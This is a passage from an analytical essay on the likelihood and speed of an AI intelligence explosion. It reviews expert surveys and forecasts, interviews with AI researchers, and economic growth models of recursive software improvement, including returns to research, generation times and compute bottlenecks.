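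|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically (for example, tenfold) within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) counted AI as vastly better than people if it was either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A system no more capable than a good human professional would therefore qualify if it cost a thousandth as much to run. Even with this broad definition, the median probability for the two-year horizon was only 10%.

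Respondents also thought a dramatic speed-up in technology within two years was twice as likely as vastly better AI in that time. Many apparently expect that AI could make research much faster without quickly becoming superintelligent.

People quote the result in the last row of the table most often. AI Impacts asked respondents to consider the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. Under this argument, the loop could then make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Respondents chose one of five bands for the probability that the argument was "broadly correct".

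In 2022, 33% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 46% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, and 21% chose "about even chance". In 2016 the figures were 29%, 49% and 22%. AI Impacts' summary for 2022 is that 54% gave the argument at least an about-even chance, but 67% gave it no better than an about-even chance. Grace and colleagues describe the median participant in 2023 as not expecting a rapid acceleration overall but taking the possibility seriously.

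A respondent could accept this argument and still reject the narrow scenario, because the argument applies only after AI has taken over nearly all research. Respondents thought that point was years away. In 2023, they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years.

The speeds are also very different. At ten times the previous rate, a month brings ten months' worth of progress, far too little to turn a modest system into a superintelligence. The wording places no limit on how many chips AI developers can build. And because the wording is only that the loop "could" have this effect, a respondent might consider the argument broadly correct but the outcome unlikely.

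Other questions in the same surveys bear more directly on an explosion driven by software alone. AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that only half as much research effort had gone into AI over the previous decade. In 2022 the median respondent thought there would have been 25% less progress. When respondents imagined that computing hardware had become five times cheaper rather than twenty times cheaper, the median answer was 60% less progress. Taken at face value, the first answer means that doubling the research effort raised progress by only a third, which is discouraging for a project that can add AI researchers but no chips. But Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood these questions in 2023, because surprisingly many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have eliminated all progress.

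AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey data in December 2024 and answers to questions about its methods in October 2025. As of January 2026, it had not published a newer wave of the survey.

### Forecasts of faster progress

The most precise question about acceleration comes from *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. They recruited eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting world events.

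METR measured progress in "effective compute", which combines bigger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much power for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

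They then repeated the forecast, assuming that AI had already outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only slightly, to 20.5%. The experts gave a threefold acceleration better than even odds only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Eighteen people are too few to generalize from, and METR warns that their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, these forecasters had studied whether automated research speeds up progress, and most doubted that it would cause a threefold acceleration by 2029, which is far less than a takeoff lasting weeks would require.

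The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of its forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence is imminent. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

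In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute devoted a round of questions to the idea that AI-driven research could lead to an explosion of capabilities, and published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The questions were about things that are easy to check later, such as test scores, hiring and company valuations, so the panel's view of an explosion has to be inferred from its answers.

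The median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee at the end of 2030 and $32 million at the end of 2040, compared with $14.2 million in late 2025. The median expert also expected people with at most a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies through 2040, the same share as at the time of the forecast. Someone who expected superintelligence well before 2040 would be unlikely to predict that value per employee would only slightly more than double, or that the share of inexperienced hires would stay the same. A bolder forecast was an even chance that three companies with no more than five employees each would be worth at least $10 billion each by the end of 2032.

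*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, reported that the average expert on the panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI compressing years of research into days or weeks and developing new cures for cancer by itself. A reader objected that this misdescribed the answers, and the institute later corrected its wording. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also objects that even the "slow" scenario assumed more progress than some optimistic forecasters expect. Experts who expected less than that had no scenario that matched their view. The rapid scenario describes only what AI can do in 2030, and AI could reach that point by improving steadily for five years.

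The panel's expectations have since risen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026 to a repeated question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity and a 24% chance that it would matter about as much as agriculture. They gave an 11% chance to the top level, which compares AI to the rise of humans. An intelligence explosion before 2040 would presumably fall in that level, but so would slower progress that had as large an impact.

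### Twenty-five interviews

Surveys of this kind seldom show why people answer as they do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) used interviews to explore those reasons. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to take part, and they were interviewed for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had done so before, nine were academics ranging from doctoral students to professors, three came from other companies, and two came from non-profit organisations.

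The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which in turn does the same faster and better, until the process sustains itself without human help. This definition does not specify how long the process takes, how many projects take part or its starting point.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement.

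The participants' reasons for worrying help explain this. In 18 interviews, they worried that automated research would amplify every other danger from AI, and in 17, that AI would develop faster than people and institutions could understand or control it. Both could happen over several years, so participants could be alarmed without believing in a takeoff lasting weeks.

Seventeen participants described roughly the same path. AI first becomes very good at writing code and makes researchers faster. It then handles parts of a research project while people set the direction, and finally it runs whole projects by itself. On this account, AI contributes more and more to research before any explosion begins, which conflicts with the idea of an explosion from a low starting point. One scientist at a frontier developer criticised the "all or nothing view", in which self-improvement doesn't exist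 until somebody gets it working, and said the change seemed "much more gradual".

The participants disagreed about what comes after that. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, though some of them saw it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve. Five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between doing research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, that experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which, and that AI models tend to learn what is typical in their training data rather than what is exceptional. Two participants thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty lay in checking them.

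A scientist at a frontier developer described something closer to a threshold, arguing that human time will stop limiting progress once a model can reliably judge and rank its own answers. Of all the interviews, this one comes closest to Yudkowsky's picture of a self-improver that suddenly passes a critical point, though the scientist did not estimate how fast progress would be after that.

Field and colleagues found that most researchers at frontier developers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One professor, however, saw nothing to stop AI from doing a doctoral student's work. All the company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly at work, often with encouragement from their leaders. An academic said that people who raise it at a university risk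 looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

Both sides had an explanation for the gap. A former company researcher said that people inside had watched one confident objection after another prove false. Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for these companies, which also have investors to impress. The interviews don't show which explanation is right. Company researchers see unreleased systems, so they are probably better informed about what AI can do now. They have less of an advantage in predicting how quickly superintelligence would follow, because nobody has seen it happen.

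The study's sample was not random. Seven participants had written papers that came up in searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight had taken part in workshops on related topics, and the other ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. Researchers who never think about the subject were unlikely to be included, so "20 of 25" does not imply 80% of the field. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before asking about an intelligence explosion, the interviewers brought up *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year, and described it to anyone who had not read it.

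The counts are also less reliable than they look. Field alone decided which themes to count, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted the transcripts into categories for the study's charts, including the one on how seriously participants took the risk. A theme's count includes only the people who raised it in a loosely structured conversation, so the 14 who did not mention computing power may still think it matters.

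### How much weight do these opinions deserve?

Most people invited to take part in these studies do not. The response rate was 31% for Müller and Bostrom's survey, 17% for AI Impacts' in 2022 and 15% for its 2023 survey, and 14% of the people Field and colleagues invited agreed to an interview. If people who find the subject silly are less likely to reply, the results will overstate how common belief in an intelligence explosion is. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he would not think of answering such a biased questionnaire.

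Müller and Bostrom checked whether sceptics were staying away by pressing 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply. Only three did. Two of them were among the most-cited authors, and both expected human-level AI sooner than the average for that group. Three replies prove very little, but they give no sign that sceptics were avoiding the survey. In 2023 Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague about the survey's content and offered a $50 reward. They found no evidence of a large bias where they checked.

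The effect of wording is a more serious problem. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents by what year human-level AI would reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it would be by a given year. The two questions are equivalent in principle, but the first group put even odds on human-level AI within 17 years and the second within 34. The combined forecast was 2047 when they asked when machines would outperform people at every task, but 2116 when they asked about every occupation.

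If such changes can move a forecast by decades, an estimate of a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years isn't exact, and it would be unwise to treat it as different from 5% or 20%. Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which the way of asking changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of very unlikely events. Müller and Bostrom's survey allowed only whole percentages, so a respondent who thought a two-year takeoff had a one-in-a-thousand chance had to choose between 0% and 1%.

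The median probability that superintelligence would follow within two years was 10% in 2012–13 and in all three AI Impacts surveys, a period that covers the whole rise of language models. Perhaps researchers have a settled view that these events did not affect. But Müller and Bostrom counted the two years from when AI matches a typical person in most professions, while AI Impacts counted them from when AI beats everyone at everything. Superintelligence should follow much sooner from the second point, so the identical answers suggest that many respondents did not think closely about the definitions and chose 10% as a convenient way to say "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

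Researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have been less stable. The date by which they gave it even odds of arriving moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether this was a real response to progress or a return to an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2023 forecast was 24 years ahead, and so was the median of 2050 that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave in spring 2026, assuming such AI arrives this century. The 2016 and 2022 forecasts were further off and don't fit the habit, but the two later ones do, which is a reason to be wary.

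There is better evidence on the accuracy of shorter-term forecasts, because many of them have already come due. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that language models scored much higher than expected on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters were further off than the experts.

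The institute's current panel has also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though one reader noted that this was only five problems out of 15, so the score is a rough measure. In spring 2026 the experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

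Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics have moved earlier. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem within 27 years, or by about 2050. Their examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Two years later, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The later forecast is at least ten years more optimistic, though it also counts AI that only helps.

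Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate or even too high. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, covers 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five difficult tests, one in machine learning research and one in mathematics. They were too high on a test of software engineering and too low on the other two. The forecasters also underestimated the combined annual revenue of three leading AI companies, predicting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Most of them were junior, and half expected human-level AI by 2030, which is an unusual outlook. Those who expected it later did about equally well on the tests, so that outlook does not explain the group's accuracy.

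Experts who underestimate ordinary progress may also underestimate how fast a takeoff would be, so it is reasonable to raise their 10% estimate somewhat. Their errors do not show how much to raise it, and are better evidence that human-level AI will arrive earlier than the surveys suggest. Suppose the true chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI is 30%, rather than the median answer of 10%. If a third of such takeoffs would finish within a few months, and a third of those would involve a single project with a low starting point, the narrow scenario would have a chance of about 3%. Both thirds are illustrative, because no survey has asked researchers for either.

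## What decides whether self-improvement speeds up or dies away?

Bostrom's formula divides design effort by difficulty, but he gave no way to measure either. Economists who study innovation have a similar model that researchers can fit to data, and several recent studies of intelligence explosions build on it.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the idea with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough good ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers because the easy ideas have gone, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress fizzles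 out because the work gets harder faster than the workforce grows.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the arithmetic gives infinite efficiency eight months after the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because each doubling also doubles the workforce.

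### A model with two exponents

The economist Charles Jones published the standard version of this model in 1995. With ^ marking a power, it says:

**Rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)**

*A* is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work a given amount of compute can do. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The two exponents do most of the work:

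- λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating.
- β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's percentage growth falls by about 30% each time the technology doubles.

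Percentage growth slows if the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero. Jones suggested that technology kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, grew too.

AI changes this because better software supplies more labour. Suppose AI does all the research, and *C* is the amount of compute it runs on. Then *L* = *C* × *A*, since doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting this into the equation gives:

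**Rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)**

Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency multiplies this rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Growth therefore accelerates if λ/β is above one. When research effort grows steadily, this ratio equals the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

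Papers on this subject define *r* differently. Forethought's report uses it for the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for the whole exponent on *A*, which is 1 + λ − β. The two are easy to confuse because both pass one when λ equals β. With λ at 1 and β at a third, Forethought's *r* is 3 and Ord's is about 1.7.

### An explosion can be slow

The threshold determines whether progress speeds up, but a process that speeds up can still take years. The table shows how long ten doublings of software efficiency, an improvement of about a thousandfold, would take for different values of λ and β. It covers two cases: a first doubling that takes six months, which was Forethought's estimate of the pace in early 2025, and one that takes a month.

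| λ | β | λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, first takes six months | Ten doublings, first takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 111% | 100 months | 17 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 60 months | 10 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 45 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 76% | 23 months | 3.9 months |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 63% | 16 months | 2.7 months |

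With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, self-improvement sustains itself, but a thousandfold gain still takes almost four years. Raising β to 0.75 turns the explosion into a fizzle, and the same gain takes a little over eight years. A fizzle that starts at one month per doubling reaches a thousandfold gain in 17 months, well before an explosion that starts at six months per doubling. Over this range, the starting speed matters more than whether self-improvement sustains itself.

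Forethought makes a similar point about self-improvement that dies away. If returns are 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Forethought thinks this is roughly as fast as the most advanced systems were improving in 2025 from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, so ten is only an illustration. To fit ten doublings into the three months the narrow scenario allows, the first can take at most about 12 days in the third row of the table and 34 days in the last row. The scenario therefore requires very high returns or a very fast start, and is more plausible with both.

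A fast start would have to come from a jump in research labour. In the model, the speed of progress scales with labour to the power λ. If λ is 0.6, shortening the first doubling from six months to one month takes about 20 times as much labour, and shortening it to a week takes about 230 times as much.

Forethought does expect a large jump. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Forethought estimated that this number was probably hundreds of thousands in 2025 and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. Even so, it roughly estimates that the first doubling after full automation would take a month or two. The first AI systems that can do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought,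 in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

The jump also depends on AI going from doing little of the research to doing nearly all of it in one step. If AI takes over the work piece by piece, the extra labour arrives gradually, and much of the speed-up comes before full automation.

### Measuring the returns

Researchers can estimate λ/β before AI does any research, because the same ratio applies when people do the work. They measure how fast the software in some field has improved and divide by how fast the research effort has grown. Forethought collected estimates from several fields, most of them made by Epoch AI:

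| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Amount of data an AI needs to learn by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure shows how rough the method can be. The median class of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. Forethought used American programming jobs and computer science degrees as a stand-in for research effort, and these grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives four, but Forethought advises treating that number with particular caution.

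Forethought gave most weight to image recognition, the field closest to modern AI, and then adjusted its estimate upward for two reasons. First, gains from better training algorithms multiply with gains from other sources, such as better ways of running a finished model. Second, measures of efficiency largely leave out new abilities. Forethought judged that each adjustment might double the estimate, which gave a best guess of about 1 to 4.

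All this progress happened while the stock of chips was growing quickly. More chips let researchers run more experiments, and some algorithms only became worth inventing once there was enough compute to use them. To allow for a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowered its best guess to between 0.5 and 2. The threshold is in the middle of that range, so self-improvement would die away at the low end and speed up at the high end. Forethought's upward and downward adjustments are also judgements rather than measurements, and each is about as large as the quantity being estimated.

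Figures from human research are also hard to apply to AI because human researchers have different training and hunches, whereas a million copies of one model may all have the same idea. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that adding agents and compute brings more repetition and loss, and expects progress closer to linear than exponential. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a related worry about science as a whole. Individual researchers have been producing more while collective progress has slowed by most measures, and he thinks AI makes this worse because everyone uses similar models and their ideas grow alike.

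In the growth model, this would mean that λ is lower for AI than for people. If λ fell from 0.6 to 0.4 with β at 0.5, the ratio would drop from 1.2 to 0.8, and self-improvement would die away instead of speeding up. But AI researchers might coordinate better than people do, since copies of a model can share everything they learn. The historical estimates are based on human researchers, so we can't use them to determine whether λ would be lower or higher for AI.

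### Do ideas run out?

Thorstad objects that nearly every field of research runs into diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the first catches are easy but the remaining fish are warier and live further down. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved for sale in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

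Thorstad's example closest to AI is Moore's law, under which the capability of computer chips doubles about every two years. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up that pace only by using vastly more money and labour.

But β already accounts for falling productivity, and the growth model still allows an explosion. By Thorstad's own figures, 43 years of doubling every two years makes about 21 doublings. If productivity fell eighteenfold and the pace held steady, research effort must have grown about eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives returns of about five, similar to the 5 to 7 that Davidson estimates for computing hardware. Returns of five would have been more than enough for an explosion if faster chips could have done the research themselves and nothing else had held them back.

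Thorstad has a stronger argument about how long the acceleration has to last. He thinks a long period of exponential or faster growth is improbable to begin with, so anyone who predicts one needs very good evidence that the growth will continue as intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude. A high rate of return today is not enough evidence. Forethought accepts part of this, since the returns must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best performance a given stock of chips allows.

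Forethought replies that there is no good reason to expect this limit to be just above the first AI that can automate research. Humans are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, only the first on Earth with enough intelligence to do science. The first such AI will also probably have used orders of magnitude more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be plenty of waste to remove. These are good reasons to expect a lot of room for improvement, but we can infer less from them about how quickly anyone could use it, because returns could fall below one while most of the room is left.

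Some kinds of improvement will certainly run out early. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If these already use half of the chip's capacity, they can only get twice as fast. AI might be very good at this sort of work and cause a burst of progress that ends when the easy gains are gone. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. During a growth spurt, a company could measure returns above one and wrongly conclude that an explosion had begun.

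Thorstad also asks what people mean when they say that intelligence has grown by some enormous factor. Most growth models measure efficiency instead, which avoids this question. Ord points out that an explosion in efficiency is an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Measuring efficiency could understate what would happen, because AIs doing research could also spend their time making AI smarter. It could also overstate what would happen, because recent progress has relied heavily on training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would make current methods work well where no such check exists.

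Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating the AI abilities that are useful for improving algorithms from those that are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the first kind has to improve for the feedback loop to keep going. Software progress could therefore accelerate for some time and produce AI that is brilliant at optimising AI code but still mediocre at much else. The narrow scenario ends in superintelligence, so it also requires the gains to carry over to nearly all intellectual work.

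### The time it takes to go round the loop

Whenever λ is greater than β, the growth equation implies that *A* grows faster and faster until it reaches infinity on a particular date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote, and mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen, but he was interested in which assumption produces it.

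The equation treats every improvement as if it immediately helped with the next one. In reality, each round of improvement has a generation time, a term Ord borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He proved that growth reaches a vertical asymptote only if two conditions both hold:

1. The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite length of time.
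2. The improvements, added together, have no upper limit.

An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985 satisfies both. Suppose AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … sums to four years, so the model gives infinite speed by the end of year four.

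The generation times have to shrink fast enough that their total is finite. If the *n*th round took 2/*n* years (2 years, then 1, then ⅔, then ½), the generation times would approach zero, but their total would still grow without limit and there would be no asymptote. The size of each improvement hardly matters here. Adding the same fixed amount in every round is enough to reach infinity in a finite time if the generation times shrink like Solomonoff's, but no finite improvement per round is enough if the generation time is fixed.

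Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A minimum generation time removes the asymptote but still allows drastic change. Suppose that no generation in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months. At the end of year four, computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. They would keep doubling in speed every three months and be about 500 million times as fast as at the start by the end of year ten.

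Growth can stay faster than exponential even with a fixed generation time, if each round multiplies ability by more than the last. Ord considers a loop in which every round adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million, which takes fifteen months at three months a round. Ord regards this kind of growth, faster than exponential but with no asymptote, as the default once a model takes generation times into account.

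Forethought had already concluded that training time would more likely delay an explosion than prevent one. Developers could use some of their gains in efficiency to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could train a system with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time, cutting a two-month run to about three weeks. They would also have a strong reason to hurry, since a system that took months to train might be out of date before it was finished. Forethought accepts that training runs may not shrink like this, or that shortening them may use up the gains that progress depends on.

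Both accounts allow for very fast progress, but they put a practical limit on the narrow scenario. A three-month takeoff has time for one three-month round or about four three-week rounds. A thousandfold improvement would have to happen in a single step with one round, while with four rounds each system would have to be more than five times as good as its predecessor. Quicker improvements that leave the model itself unchanged could allow many more rounds, but only if their gains lasted longer than Ord expects.

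Ord describes a more likely course for an explosion. As AI takes over more of the research, the generation time falls from the pace of human work towards that of machines, and growth is faster than exponential. When the generation time can fall no further, growth settles into a very rapid exponential, then levels off as software approaches some ceiling. On this account, the acceleration happens while AI is gradually replacing people, so outsiders who knew the leading developers' generation times could watch it happen. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report these times.

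Those outsiders could not tell from an early acceleration how it would end. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many readers of the economic models would expect an asymptote. Ord shows that growth rates could keep rising in that pattern forever without producing one.

### How strong is the loop now?

The growth model assumes that AI does all the research, so that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research effort. In 2026 people still do much of the work, and the same doubling adds less. Cunningham and colleagues modelled this situation as a product of three factors:

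- the returns to research effort, or λ/β
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient.

If the product is above one, progress keeps accelerating on its own. They estimated the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. For the third factor they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI's results on many tests into one score. Their figures imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score.

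The second factor is the hardest to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be to keep the loop going. With returns of one, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort. The 4.5 points from the last doubling must therefore make research twice as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that each point had added only about 9% since coding agents came into use. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency makes research about one and a half times as productive. The product of the three factors is then about 0.6, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself.

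In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) estimated a much larger gap, with the loop falling short of sustaining itself by a factor of roughly five to ten. His chart of the loop's strength links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which a gap of that size means a product of between 0.1 and 0.2. Because the factors multiply, a low value for any one of them could make the product that small. The table starts from Cunningham and colleagues' figures and changes one input at a time. The last two rows use illustrative inputs, not Naam's own, to show what would produce a gap like his.

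| Inputs | Product | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' estimates | 0.6 | 1.7 times |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 | Already strong enough |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Each point adds 2% to research productivity instead of 9% | 0.13 | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort are 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.15 | 7 times |

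The second and third rows use published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list alongside the one they chose. The tenfold figure covers every kind of software improvement, while the threefold and 2.5-fold figures cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. If the other inputs stay the same, choosing the broader measure moves the loop from well below the threshold to above it.

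A gap of five to ten times requires either that AI adds very little to real research or that progress takes far more resources than Cunningham and colleagues assume. Naam argues for both. He thinks real research is harder for AI than tests suggest, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also sees no runaway acceleration in recent trends. But he says he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the subject needs better data.

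Naam's estimate is a reasonable basis for doubting that the loop is already close to self-sustaining acceleration, but the range of inputs is too wide to treat "5–10×" as a measurement. The estimate also describes the loop as it was in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues found ample evidence that the 9% figure had been rising, and their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

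They also suggest another way to estimate how much improvements in AI capability add to research effort. The amount depends on the share of a developer's research budget spent on running AI researchers, and on how well a better AI can substitute for more copies. Existing estimates of the second quantity range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, combined with their other figures, the loop sustains itself once running AI researchers takes up about half of the research budget, but at 0.15 even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

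That share is growing quickly from a low level. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth has opposite effects on the estimate. It strengthens the loop by giving AI a larger role in research, but it also means that research effort is growing faster than the threefold a year that Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If algorithms do not improve faster in response, the returns to that effort are below one. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of any developer's research spending goes on running AI researchers.

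## Would scarce compute or hard-to-automate work stop it?

The simplest form of the growth model assumes that research needs only labour, which AI can supply. AI research also needs chips for experiments, time for training runs and, so far, human judgement. If AI multiplies only the labour, these other requirements may hold progress back.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can take over the work of 90 of them. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, which is a little over five times as fast. Even if AI does its part instantly, the ten days of human work remain, so the project can never go more than ten times as fast unless someone finds a way to skip the human part.

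### When one input runs short

Two inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes if one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a company can swap one for the other. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is 0, a company keeps the same amount of compute per researcher, because it needs the two in fixed proportions. If the elasticity is 1, the company doubles its compute per researcher, and if it is 2, the company quadruples it.

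If labour grows but the stock of chips doesn't, the speed of progress approaches a maximum when the value is below 1 and has no maximum when it is 1 or above. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the maximum speeds with a standard formula, giving labour and compute equal weight. The table adds results from the same formula for large but finite increases in labour.

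| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | From a million times the labour | From unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
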